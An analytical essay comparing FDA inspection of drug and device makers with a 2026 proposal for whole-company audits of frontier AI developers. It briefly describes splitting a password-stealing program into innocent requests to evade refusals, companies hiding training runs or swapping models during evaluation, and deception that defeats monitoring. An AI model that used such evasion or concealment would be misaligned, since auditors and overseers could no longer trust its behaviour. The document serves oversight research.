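Ranbaxy, another Indian maker of generics, gave false information directly to the FDA. Its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies on May 13, 2013. Florence, Luce and colleagues (2013) explain in *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* that the company admitted making and distributing adulterated drugs from two Indian plants, failing to file required reports, and making false statements to the agency. The plants were at Paonta Sahib and Dewas. Business Standard reported that Ranbaxy admitted in court papers to selling batches it had improperly manufactured, stored and tested.

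The fabrication concerned laboratory work, particularly the stability program, in which a laboratory should test stored samples at set intervals, often months apart. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it reported. It also ran tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. The resulting records look the same as those of a laboratory that keeps to its schedule. An investigator would have to compare the reported dates with another source, such as the instrument logs, and would need a reason to make the effort.

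An insider can supply that reason. Eban (2013), in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'*, reported that the court unsealed a whistleblower's lawsuit against the company on the day of the plea. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, had filed it after taking his concerns to the FDA. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Somebody who has worked inside the firm can tell investigators which files are false and where the real data are, so they don't have to suspect every file equally.

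It's hard to say how much the FDA would have found without him. The inspections at Dewas that Ranbaxy acknowledged in its plea took place in 2006 and 2008, and they found problems. But the civil suit covered 26 products made at various times between April 2003 and September 2010, according to the Alaska Department of Law. If the suit's allegations are right, substandard drugs were leaving the plants for about three years before the 2006 inspection and for two years after the 2008 one. Ranbaxy settled the civil claims, so no court tested them.

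In 2008 the FDA was still not satisfied with the repairs at either Ranbaxy plant, and in early 2009 it stopped reviewing applications, according to GaBI Online's *Ranbaxy pays US$500 million to resolve US litigation* (2013). For Paonta Sahib it used its Application Integrity Policy, which PharmaCompass' *FDA 483 Alert* mentions in comparing the Ranbaxy and Intas cases. The policy lets the agency suspend its review of a firm's applications when it has reason to doubt the data in them. A consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, followed in 2012. In 2013 the company agreed to pay $500 million, of which $150 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture and $350 million settled the civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* (2013). Ranbaxy pointed out that the conduct was several years old and that its current managers had cooperated.

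Ranbaxy's insider could file a lawsuit and go to a federal agency. The assistant manager at Intas took the ordinary route of telling a superior in the same laboratory, who did nothing for six days. Intas had a written data integrity procedure at the time. In its warning letter, the FDA asked whether the company would appoint a chief integrity officer with the power to protect the anonymity of employees who report problems and to have any potential breach investigated.

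### Purolea and the procedures an AI agent wrote

Purolea, a small firm in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic products, including one for shingles and one for genital herpes. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), an investigator saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas during a three-day inspection in October 2025. The investigator also saw a loading-bay door that opened the manufacturing area to the outdoors.

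These were faults in the facilities subsystem, and nearly every other subsystem had faults too. Purolea had released finished products without testing them for microbes. It had accepted its suppliers' certificates for ingredients without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable, even for ingredients at high risk of a contaminant that has killed people. It had never validated its manufacturing processes. The quality unit had not made sure anyone reviewed the batch records before a product shipped.

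The firm told investigators that it had used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production records to comply with FDA requirements. When they pointed out that it had not validated its processes, the firm said it hadn't known this was required because the AI agent had never mentioned it. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) calls this the first time the FDA has cited a drug maker for relying improperly on AI in its manufacturing duties.

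The quality unit's duty to approve or reject procedures long predates AI and applies no matter who drafts them. Purolea would have broken the same rule by adopting a consultant's documents without reading them. The FDA told the firm that a human representative of the quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for this work, but it did not forbid the use of AI. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) also said that the action does not mean the agency is against AI.

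Review of this kind would catch many errors, but perhaps not the AI agent's failure to mention process validation. A reviewer who finds every written procedure accurate can still overlook a missing one, unless they already know what the regulations require. If Purolea's staff had known that, they would not have needed the AI agent to tell them. An AI developer that used its own models to draft its safety procedures would face the same difficulty.

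Purolea stopped making drugs. Some of its products were still in distribution and had not expired, so the FDA asked how the firm would verify that they met their specifications. The agency also advised Purolea, if it wants to resume production, to hire a consultant to perform a "comprehensive six-system audit" of the entire operation. The six subsystems are therefore used to plan a firm's repairs as well as its inspection.

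### Careless firms and dishonest ones

The failures of Purolea's quality unit reflected the condition of the rest of the firm. Nobody had reviewed the procedures or batch records. That alone would have given an investigator good reason to check production, the laboratory and the ingredients, all of which had serious faults. This sort of carelessness leaves gaps, such as a missing test or an unsigned record, that investigators can find by reading the firm's documents.

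Intas was harder to assess because many of its records were complete but wrong. An investigator who began with a summary of its environmental monitoring would have found nothing to follow up. The problems showed up in material that staff had not prepared for inspectors, including the plates themselves, the contents of the bins and the raw chromatography data, which the investigators had the laboratory reprocess consistently. The times printed on the weighing slips also did not match the laboratory's electronic log. Because faults kept turning up in areas the quality unit was supposed to oversee, the investigators concluded that the unit was failing. They reached this conclusion from evidence in the laboratory, rather than by starting with the quality unit's files.

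The FDA covers only some subsystems on each visit. If investigators at Intas had examined only the quality unit's files and, say, packaging, they might have found much less. The minimum inspection works best at firms that keep honest records, and investigators can't tell from the records alone whether a firm does.

A record with no failures can be a warning sign. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one sample in a thousand exceeds its limit in an honest laboratory, and that a plant takes 5,000 samples. The chance that none of them exceeds it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. An investigator would need the real rate at comparable plants before drawing any conclusion, since a very clean plant might go years without a bad result. But when the expected number of failures is well above zero and the reported number is zero, recounting a few samples takes little work. An auditor of an AI developer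 could do something similar by rerunning a few safety tests from the raw outputs when a long series of summaries contains no failures.

Even recounting works only when investigators are on site. According to KFF Health News, the FDA inspected only 3% of the relevant sites in India in 2022. If the truck had left a day earlier, the investigators would have had fewer scraps to piece together.

### When patients depend on a failed plant

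The FDA decided that the quality unit at Intas was not ensuring reliable data. Because all the plant's products relied on that unit and the same laboratory, the FDA had no sound basis for clearing any one of them. In its letter of June 2, 2023, it therefore found that all drugs made at the plant were subject to refusal at the border.

In the same letter, the agency exempted 25 products with "shortage implications", including cisplatin and carboplatin. The exemption required an independent third party to certify each batch after examining its manufacturing records, test results, deviations and environmental monitoring. For batches already made and waiting for distribution, an independent laboratory also had to repeat the tests three times. Intas had to report sterility failures and complaints to the agency's drug shortage staff at once.

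For these products the FDA had, in effect, replaced the quality unit with an outside reviewer. This is a sensible way to keep a drug available when the plant's equipment works but nobody can trust its oversight. But the reviewer had to rely on many of the plant's own records, and if an analyst had recorded no colonies on a plate that had some, the reviewer would see a clean result. Patients could also have received a drug before anyone outside Intas had certified it, because the FDA's letter describes the certification as "retrospective" and allows 45 days from the release of a batch. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Balances Urgent Need For Platinum Chemotherapies* (2023) reported instead that batches could be exported only after passing a 45-day review.

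The exemption did not reopen the plant right away either. MDedge reported in mid-June that the company's US subsidiary had no date for restarting production. In August, Senator Warnock's office was still asking, in its *Letter to Commissioner Califf re Chemotherapy Drug Shortage* (2023), how the FDA was working with Intas to reopen the plant "quickly and safely". A regulator that condemns the supplier of half a market should expect letters like this, and so should an auditor who condemns one of the few frontier AI developers.

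The FDA regularly grants exemptions of this kind. Its report *Drug Shortages CY 2023* counts 97 instances that year in which the agency used regulatory flexibility to prevent or ease a shortage, affecting 58 products. The FDA's shortage staff can see the observations from every drug inspection, and compliance officials normally consult that staff before deciding how to handle a failing plant. The agency thus judges whether a firm is in control by what investigators find there, and decides separately how to treat each of the firm's products, also considering who needs the product and whether anyone else can make it. The agency had no such reason to be lenient with Purolea, and it objected that the firm was selling unapproved drugs for serious diseases.

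Nobody can calculate the harm the Intas plant would have done by staying open. To estimate how many patients would have received a contaminated or substandard injection, researchers would need accurate test results from the plant, and its staff had been tearing those up. Researchers could estimate how many patients went without platinum drugs, because pharmacies and hospitals keep records of what they use.

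## How medical device inspections cover design and change

A drug inspector checks whether a factory can make the same tablet every time. The inspector takes the formula as given because FDA reviewers judge it when they decide on the drug's application. Companies that make medical devices, such as pacemakers and infusion pumps, often redesign products that are already on sale, and even a factory that builds every unit to specification will reproduce the flaws in a bad design.

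The FDA's first manufacturing rules for devices took effect in 1978. They required firms to approve changes to a finished design but did not cover how firms developed it. In 1990, Congress let the agency add rules on design work after findings that faulty design had caused a significant proportion of device recalls, according to FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026). The new rules took effect in 1997, and a new way of inspecting firms followed two years later.

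### The Quality System Inspection Technique

FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Quality Systems* (1999) introduced the Quality System Inspection Technique (QSIT), which the agency used until early 2026. It divides a device maker into seven subsystems and concentrates on four:

- management controls, which include the firm's quality policy, its resources and its internal audits
- design controls, the rules for designing a device and changing the design
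- corrective and preventive action (CAPA), in which the firm collects complaints and other signs of trouble, finds the causes and stops the problems from recurring
- production and process controls, including sterilization

Investigators have about a day to cover each of the four subsystems, and each subsystem has 6 to 15 objectives. The whole inspection takes roughly a week.

QSIT is a "top-down" inspection, in which investigators first read the procedures for a subsystem, then check a sample of records to see whether staff follow them. In what the FDA calls a "bottom-up" inspection, the investigator starts with a quality problem, such as a report of a defective unit, and works back to the firm's procedures. The QSIT guide includes tables that show how many records to sample and how confident investigators can be in the result. For example, if a tenth of a firm's records were faulty, a random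 sample of 30 would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing every faulty one.

Each inspection begins and ends with management. After covering the other subsystems, the investigator considers whether the faults in them show that senior managers are failing to provide resources or detect problems. But under QSIT, FDA policy barred investigators from reading the firm's internal audits, its supplier audits, and the results of its management reviews, in which senior managers assess how well the firm controls quality. Investigators therefore had to judge the audits and reviews indirectly. If serious problems had existed both before and after the last internal audit, then under the guide, investigators were to look critically at the firm's written audit procedures.

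Investigators get most of their leads from the firm's corrective and preventive action (CAPA) system. They pick one or two sources of data, such as complaints or repair records, and check whether the information reached the CAPA staff complete and on time. They also check whether the firm compares its sources, since a fault that looks rare in the complaints may be common in the repair records. For a significant problem, they ask whether the firm found the root cause and tested its remedy. They then examine the design records or production, depending on whether the cause lies in the design or in manufacturing.

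Abbreviated inspections covered CAPA and only one other subsystem, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *FDA Investigators Play Fast And Loose With Quality System Inspection Technique*. CAPA therefore had much the same role as the quality subsystem in a short drug inspection. The Gray Sheet's *FDA Quality System Inspection Focus Shifts To CAPA Compliance* reported that the FDA planned this emphasis from the start, although the pilot inspections had revealed management controls as a new problem area. An inspection method that starts and ends with managers is likely to find more faults there, so this finding may not mean that management was getting worse.

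### What design control requires

Design control begins, at the latest, when a firm approves its first set of requirements for a device. Early feasibility studies are exempt. From then on the firm has to do the following:

1. Write down the design inputs, which are the requirements. An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, might have to sound an alarm when the line is blocked.
2. Produce the design outputs, such as drawings and specifications.
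3. Verify the design by showing that the outputs meet the inputs.
4. Validate the design by showing that the device meets its users' needs in actual or simulated use. Any software in the device needs validation too.
5. Hold design reviews that include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review.
6. Transfer the design correctly into production specifications.

When the firm later changes the design, it returns to these steps. It must verify every change, and it must also validate the change unless it can explain in writing why verification is enough.

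Investigators judge whether a firm has adequate design procedures and follows them. They cannot cite a firm for a design they think is unsafe, so they refer doubts about the design to the FDA's device reviewers. A firm could therefore pass this part of the inspection with a poor design, although sound validation should have exposed the problem.

### The method since February 2026

On February 2, 2026, the FDA replaced QSIT with Compliance Program 7382.850. The new program has six subsystems, which the FDA calls quality management system (QMS) areas.

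| Subsystem | What investigators want to establish | Examples of what they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Change control | The firm evaluates the risks of a change before making it | Changes to products, processes and purchasing |
| Design and development | Design work results in a safe and effective device | Design inputs, reviews, software validation |
| Management oversight | Senior managers provide resources and take risk into account | Management reviews, staffing, planning |
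| Measurement, analysis and improvement | The firm finds and reduces risks | Complaints, internal audits, corrective and preventive action |
| Outsourcing and purchasing | Outside work and purchased parts meet requirements | Control of contractors and suppliers |
| Production and service provision | Production and servicing result in a safe and effective device | Process validation, sterilization, traceability |

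Investigators check whether firms meet four other legal duties, where they apply. Firms must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and must also report repairs and recalls made to reduce a health risk. They must put a unique identifier on each device and track certain high-risk devices, such as some implants.

The FDA divides the six subsystems into 54 elements. Investigators must cover 23 of them (22 if the product isn't sterile) when a firm has no inspection history or before the FDA approves a high-risk device. Most other inspections require only one element from each subsystem, chosen according to the risks of the firm's products. FDA (2026) told device makers at an April town hall that every inspection now touches all the main parts of the firm, and that investigators routinely go beyond the minimum. This is broader than an abbreviated QSIT inspection,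 but it can be shallow, because an investigator could satisfy the minimum for change control by looking only at changes in purchasing.

Investigators can now take the subsystems in any order, and they choose records by risk instead of using statistical samples. If a firm made 300 changes last year and one of them was dangerous, a random sample of 30 would have a 10% chance of including it. An investigator who starts with the riskiest changes is probably more likely to find it. But records chosen this way give little evidence of how common faults are across the firm.

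A significant deficiency in even one subsystem should lead to an initial OAI classification. Before choosing a regulatory action, the FDA also considers the firm's history, its response, and the risk to patients if the device became unavailable. Investigators should consider how requirements depend on each other. For example, a firm controls component quality partly through purchasing and partly by measuring the product, so faults in both can amount to a major deficiency.

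### Why the FDA retired QSIT, and what industry thinks

The FDA said at the town hall that it retired QSIT because the regulation QSIT matched had changed. The Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on the same day as the new program, incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard that regulators in many countries use. The FDA did not claim that QSIT had been missing serious faults.

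Hogan Lovells, a law firm that represents device makers, calls QSIT "rigid" and too reliant on static flowcharts in *FDA updates compliance program inspection manual for the QMSR age*, with risk management mostly confined to design. But firms valued QSIT's predictability because it let them prepare, and Informa Pharma Intelligence reported complaints about investigators who didn't follow it. Letting firms prepare makes an inspection fairer in one sense, but it may also mean that investigators see a firm at its best.

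Inspections under the new program are harder to rehearse for. Mullen and Baumhardt (2026), in *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR*, object that the FDA "does not elaborate" on how it will use product risks to evaluate compliance, though they consider the program "not a huge departure" from QSIT. Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) describes a significant shift and notes that the FDA released the program only three days before it took effect. The program also cited a 2022 draft of guidance that the agency had finalized in 2025.

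The most contentious change gives investigators access to internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. A lawyer quoted in Citeline's *QUOTED. Dennis Gucciardo* had raised concerns about this access when the regulation was still a proposal. Ropes & Gray found that the day after the regulation took effect, the FDA's website still listed as current its old policy against reading audit reports. Mullen and Baumhardt wonder whether firms will now put less detail in their internal audits. This seems a serious risk, because an internal audit is useful only if its author is willing to write down bad news. But an investigator who can't read the audits has trouble telling whether managers knew about a problem and ignored it.

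There is little evidence so far on how well the new method works. By early May the FDA had conducted just over 100 inspections under the new regulation, according to RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*. Risk management drew the most observations in the first two months, according to RAPS's *FDA officials say risk management is biggest hurdle for inspections under QMSR* (2026). That may only reflect where investigators looked, since the new program centers on risk management. In October an industry executive said that device makers were coming to accept the regulation after "early jitters", according to RAPS's *QMSR*.

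### A software change and fourteen complaints

Suppose a company makes infusion pumps, and nurses complain that the alarm for a blocked line goes off too easily. In March the company's programmers change the software so that the alarm sounds after 60 seconds of blockage instead of 20. An FDA investigator arrives in September.

The complaint file contains 14 reports of late alarms, all from pumps with the new software. Several come from wards for premature babies, where even a short interruption of certain drugs can cause harm. The company closed each complaint separately, on the grounds that the pump had met its specification. Nobody compared the 14 or looked for a common cause, which is a CAPA failure. The investigator also checks whether the company should have reported any of the cases to the FDA.

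The change record comes next. The programmers verified that the alarm sounds after 60 seconds, but they didn't validate the change or explain why they hadn't. Verification was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the programmers themselves had written the 60 seconds into the requirements. A simulation with a premature baby's drug and flow rate might have shown that 60 seconds is too long. The risk analysis covers false alarms but not the new hazard of late ones.

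Under the 2026 program, this record belongs to the element "Product and Process Changes". The clauses listed for another element, "Software Changes", concern software that the firm uses in its own operations, such as production and measurement, so an investigator who went by the name alone could examine the wrong software.

The design review record has three signatures, all from the programmers who made the change. The company has therefore broken the rule that a review must include someone without direct responsibility for the work.

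The investigator then turns to management. Under QSIT, investigators could check which complaint data staff had prepared for senior managers, but could not read the results of the managers' review. Now they can read both. The minutes show that managers saw only the total number of complaints, which had fallen because the false alarms had stopped. An internal audit the year before had found that the programmers were reviewing their own work, and managers had postponed the correction.

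The investigator has found faults in four of the six subsystems but none in production, where the factory installed the new software on every pump as specified.

The example is invented, but the FDA warns that poorly controlled changes to newly marketed devices often lead to complaints and repairs. When it inspects the maker of a high-risk device eight to twelve months after approval, it therefore tells investigators to examine changes to the product and to the firm's quality procedures.

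### What drug inspections leave out

None of the six drug subsystems covers design. Drug investigators examine change control, but they have no separate subsystem for following a change from its proposal to its effects on patients.

The FDA treats the lack of design rules in its drug manufacturing rules as a gap when a product is both a drug and a device, such as an injector pen sold with the drug inside. The maker may follow the drug manufacturing rules for most purposes, but it must also meet the device rules on design and development, including risk management.

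This gap would be much larger for software. Copying a program almost never introduces a fault, so nearly all faults come from the design or a later change. A bad update can reach every pump in use within days, whereas a contaminated batch of tablets harms only the patients who take them. The FDA exempts most of the lowest-risk devices from design control, but not those automated with software. An inspector who applied the drug subsystems unchanged to a software company or an AI developer would spend much of the visit on production, where there is little to find.

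## The 2026 proposal to audit the whole AI company

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues published a 48-author paper that starts from the AI developer instead of the factory. The same week, Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit to promote the idea, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), the idea is that AI companies shouldn't judge their own safety.

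Under the 2026 proposal, an auditor would verify a company's claims about safety and security and also judge the company against outside standards, because otherwise a company that claimed very little would pass easily. Both tasks require access to non-public information.

The audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms that develop between people and chatbots, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a database of AI incidents and found that it covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did no great harm. They left out slower effects on society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

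### Four ways to be right about a part and wrong about the company

The argument for auditing the whole company is that auditors can otherwise make abstraction errors, in which they draw a false conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it. Brundage and colleagues think these errors are especially likely at AI developers because the companies' systems interact, much of their work is secret and changes quickly, and auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to see. Brundage made the same case for shifting attention from models to organizations in an interview that April (Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*). The paper describes four kinds of abstraction error.

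An audit of a single product may cover only the developer's safest one. Besides its best-known chatbot, a developer has research models, previews for partners, versions tuned for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything it sells. An auditor could spend six weeks on the chatbot and find its safeguards sound while one large customer uses a version with most of the filters switched off. The report would be correct about the chatbot but would miss that version. FDA investigators reduce this risk by starting with the drugs that are hardest to make. An AI developer that chooses which product to submit has good reason to pick the one most likely to pass.

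A product's behavior depends on its standing instructions, filters and tools as well as its model, and a company can change any of these after an audit. Suppose a product passes an audit in March, when it can't browse the web, and in April the company adds a browser and loosens a filter. The company can still truthfully say that the model passed an audit, because the model hasn't changed. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have also swapped in weaker models when their servers were overloaded, without telling the evaluators who were testing their systems.

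Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A model may refuse to write a program that steals passwords, but a user could split the job into five innocent-looking pieces and request each from a different account. An auditor who read any one conversation would find nothing wrong. Researchers demonstrated this kind of attack before investigators found it in real use. An auditor who tested only the model could also judge the company too harshly, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

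Finally, a company may protect its product well and its model weights badly. An auditor who checks only the public service might find good passwords, usage limits and staff who watch for abuse, but miss that hundreds of employees can copy the weights from a storage server. A thief who gets the weights can run the model without the company's filters or any of the public service's other protections. According to the paper, at least two frontier developers have had trade secrets from their AI research stolen.

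Brundage and colleagues don't estimate how often any of these four errors occurs, and the errors overlap, since a version made for one customer usually has different settings as well. But their point that a good finding about one part doesn't clear the whole company is hard to dispute. The list is less useful to an auditor who has found a problem in one part and wants to know what it implies about the rest.

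### Three lenses

To avoid these errors, the lead auditor should combine three lenses, or views of the company:

- **Models and systems** covers every significant version of every model, along with the filters, instructions and access controls around it.
- **Computing hardware** covers which chips the company has, how well it secures them and what it uses them for.
- **Governance** covers who decides on training and release, how staff respond to incidents, and whether the culture encourages cutting corners.

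The hardware lens is useful because training a large model takes so many chips that it is hard to hide from anyone who can account for them. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and its records explain 93% of their use over 90 days. The missing 7% is 630,000 chip-days, enough to run 10,000 chips for nine weeks. The gap could come from a substantial training run that the developer didn't disclose to the auditor, or from broken machines and poor bookkeeping.

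The lenses are not subsystems in the FDA's sense. A drug factory's laboratory has staff, a manager and a budget, and an inspector can find that it is out of control. A lens is closer to a kind of evidence, and a single operation can appear in all three. For example, the controls that protect model weights from theft belong to the first lens, physical access to the data center to the second, and the company's security procedures to the third. An auditor who finds the weights badly protected has found a fault in something the company runs, but it isn't obvious which lens has failed.

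Brundage and colleagues also match the timing of audits to how fast things change. Software would monitor the live product continuously, and a training run, release or incident would trigger a review. Slow-changing matters such as governance, safety culture and incident response would get a deep assessment once or twice a year. This schedule makes sense for keeping findings up to date, but the FDA examines the quality subsystem at every visit because its condition affects how far inspectors can trust the rest. If an AI developer's governance failed in February and the next deep assessment was in December, auditors might rely on the company's records for ten months unless a review of a release exposed the problem first.

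### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how long they take and how much the auditors trust the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know which kind of audit was done.

| Level and duration | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Available in January 2026 |
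| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Partial view of how models work inside; training and testing logs; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Faults in areas the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high: several years | Full access to models, training data and relevant staff; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
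| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates with "very high uncertainty". In dating the two highest levels, they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

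A level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. Each level also rests on assumptions. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence over months, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests, but still assumes that the sampled areas represent the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 auditor assumes that the monitoring works, but no longer assumes honesty. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for situations with almost no trust, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

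Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. But an AAL-1 audit looks at one system for a few weeks, and they concede that it reveals "relatively little about the company as a whole". The recommended minimum is therefore open to most of the abstraction errors that the paper itself warns about. It may still be the right place to start, since auditors were scarce and AAL-1 was the only level they could already reach. However, a company could advertise an AAL-1 audit as if it covered everything, and many customers wouldn't know that it didn't.

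Auditors at the two lower levels would probably have missed the false laboratory records at Intas, which FDA investigators exposed by searching the premises. Brundage and colleagues list unannounced inspections only at AAL-4, a level they considered infeasible in January 2026. But unannounced visits require only permission, unlike the specialized hardware checks at that level, which need more research. Auditors could add some visits to an AAL-2 audit now, and might catch some of the fraud that they would otherwise assume is absent at that level.

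### Lessons from aviation, accounting and other industries

The paper's appendices review food safety, consumer products, safety-critical engineering, aviation, financial auditing and penetration testing, in which a company hires people to try to break into its computers. They do not cover drug manufacturing inspection. Drugs come up mainly in a historical example, that the United States began requiring approval for new drugs only after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

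Brundage and colleagues take from safety engineering the idea that safety depends on how parts interact, so testing each part separately isn't enough. They cite an investigation that blamed the Chernobyl disaster on both the reactor's design and "a remarkable range of human errors". They also want auditors to study near-misses, since minor incidents often precede serious ones.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of letting a company certify its own work. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself before two crashes killed 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator. In internal surveys, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. These employees were in much the same position as a drug maker's quality unit, with a legal duty to say no to their own employer.

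Financial auditing is the closest precedent, because accountants examine confidential records and then vouch for a company in public. They distinguish errors from fraud, which takes far more effort to detect. They examine a company's internal controls as well as its figures. But Arthur Andersen failed to stop one of the largest frauds in US history at the energy company Enron, which paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an auditor shouldn't depend on a few large clients or sell advice to a company it audits.

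Even after reforms, the US body that inspects financial auditors has repeatedly criticized them for box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues expect the same danger in AI. Companies work toward whatever the auditor measures, so a measure gets less useful once everyone knows it. Standards also take years to revise, while AI can change within months. They therefore want audits to have stable goals but flexible methods, with room for the auditor's judgement. They also propose a body that would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The government would approve its standards.

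Flexible methods make box-ticking less likely, but they also make it easier for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, as the paper acknowledges. The FDA partly addresses this problem by fixing in advance the consequences of a subsystem failing, while letting its investigators judge what to examine and how serious a fault is.

### How one finding should affect another

If an auditor learns that managers at an AI developer routinely overrule the team that tests models, what should the auditor think of the company's test results?

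The effect can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one new model in five has some dangerous ability, that safe models always pass, and that the company says its latest model passed. If the testing team would normally catch and report 90% of dangerous models, the chance that this one is dangerous falls from 20% to about 2.4% (0.02 ÷ 0.82). If auditors then find that managers interfere so often that only 30% of dangerous models would fail, the chance rises to about 15% (0.14 ÷ 0.94), roughly six times as high, even though nobody has retested the model.

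Brundage and colleagues give advice much like the FDA's on what a fault in one subsystem may mean for the others. They write that auditors can use information about governance to judge how much to trust other information, and that gaps in governance "may provide vital clues" to gaps in the protection of AI systems. Under the hardware lens, they write that a company that can't account for its chips may not understand its own activities, or may be misleading the auditor.

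The FDA goes further by telling investigators when to widen an inspection and what a failed subsystem means for the firm. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry, but they don't specify which findings should prompt this. They leave the lead auditor to combine the evidence. That could be difficult if a security firm has examined the weights, a university laboratory has tested the models and a law firm has read the board's minutes, because someone has to notice if the law firm's finding undermines the laboratory's.

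Brundage and colleagues do give one firm rule, that an auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do, if a company refuses access without a good reason. They also propose that a certificate state the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings, and be downgraded automatically when those conditions change. This idea could become a second rule. They apply it to changes over time, but it would also work across lenses. For example, if a certificate for the model tests listed "managers did not interfere with the testing team" as a condition, evidence of interference would suspend it without further debate.

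The audit report should state an overall conclusion, such as agreement with the company that the risk from its models is currently low, along with any reservations. But the paper gives no rule for reaching that conclusion, and an assurance level can't serve as one because it measures only confidence. Two auditors could therefore agree on every fault and still disagree on the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for research on an "organizational safety and security case", a structured argument that would combine the evidence.

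The paper could have borrowed a rule from financial auditing, an industry it reviews in detail. When accountants audit a US public company's internal controls over its financial reports, a single material weakness means they can't call those controls effective. This is close to the FDA's one-failure rule. One reason not to adopt such a rule in January 2026 was that, as the paper notes, nobody had agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria for judging frontier AI. Auditors would need such criteria to recognize a failed subsystem, so the rule would have been of little use without them.

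### Pilot audits in 2026

Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the organization as an action-oriented think tank that would run pilots to take auditing "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". AVERI doesn't intend to become a large audit firm. The first pilot results came on August 27, 2026, in an evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The pilot addressed a problem of access. If evaluators send their test questions to a company's servers, the company could train future models on them, and companies almost never hand over their weights. In the pilot, the questions and the weights both entered a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose owner can't read what is inside. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how it worked:

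1. Google and AVERI each submitted code and approved the other's. They could hide trade secrets in the code, provided that the hidden sections had no way to send data out.
2. The hardware confirmed that the enclave would run only the approved code.
3. The encrypted questions and weights went in, and the model answered. The questions came from an unused set belonging to MLCommons, an industry consortium.
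4. AVERI alone decrypted the answers, graded them, and gave Google a confidential report.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private questions. OpenMined's software coordinated both evaluations, according to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined's 2024 trial of the same approach used GPT-2, by then an old and tiny model, and five test questions.

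The enclave added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The protection was incomplete because AVERI agreed to let some of Google's code run without inspection, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was genuine. These compromises seem acceptable for a first attempt, but a very suspicious auditor would reject both.

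The pilot was narrow for an audit of a company. It covered one model, which Google had described as the fastest and cheapest in its family. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the model "frontier class", but it had been generally available for 13 months and was not the best even when it came out. It was therefore probably more than a year behind the leading models, which would put it outside the paper's own definition of frontier AI. The enclave can show which code ran during the test, but not whether customers get the same model with the same filters. No score was made public. The pilot was useful mainly because it removed one of the best excuses for refusing auditors access.

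METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has come closer to examining companies. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR published but had no editorial control. METR lists Amazon as a fifth partner in its pilots of such assessments.

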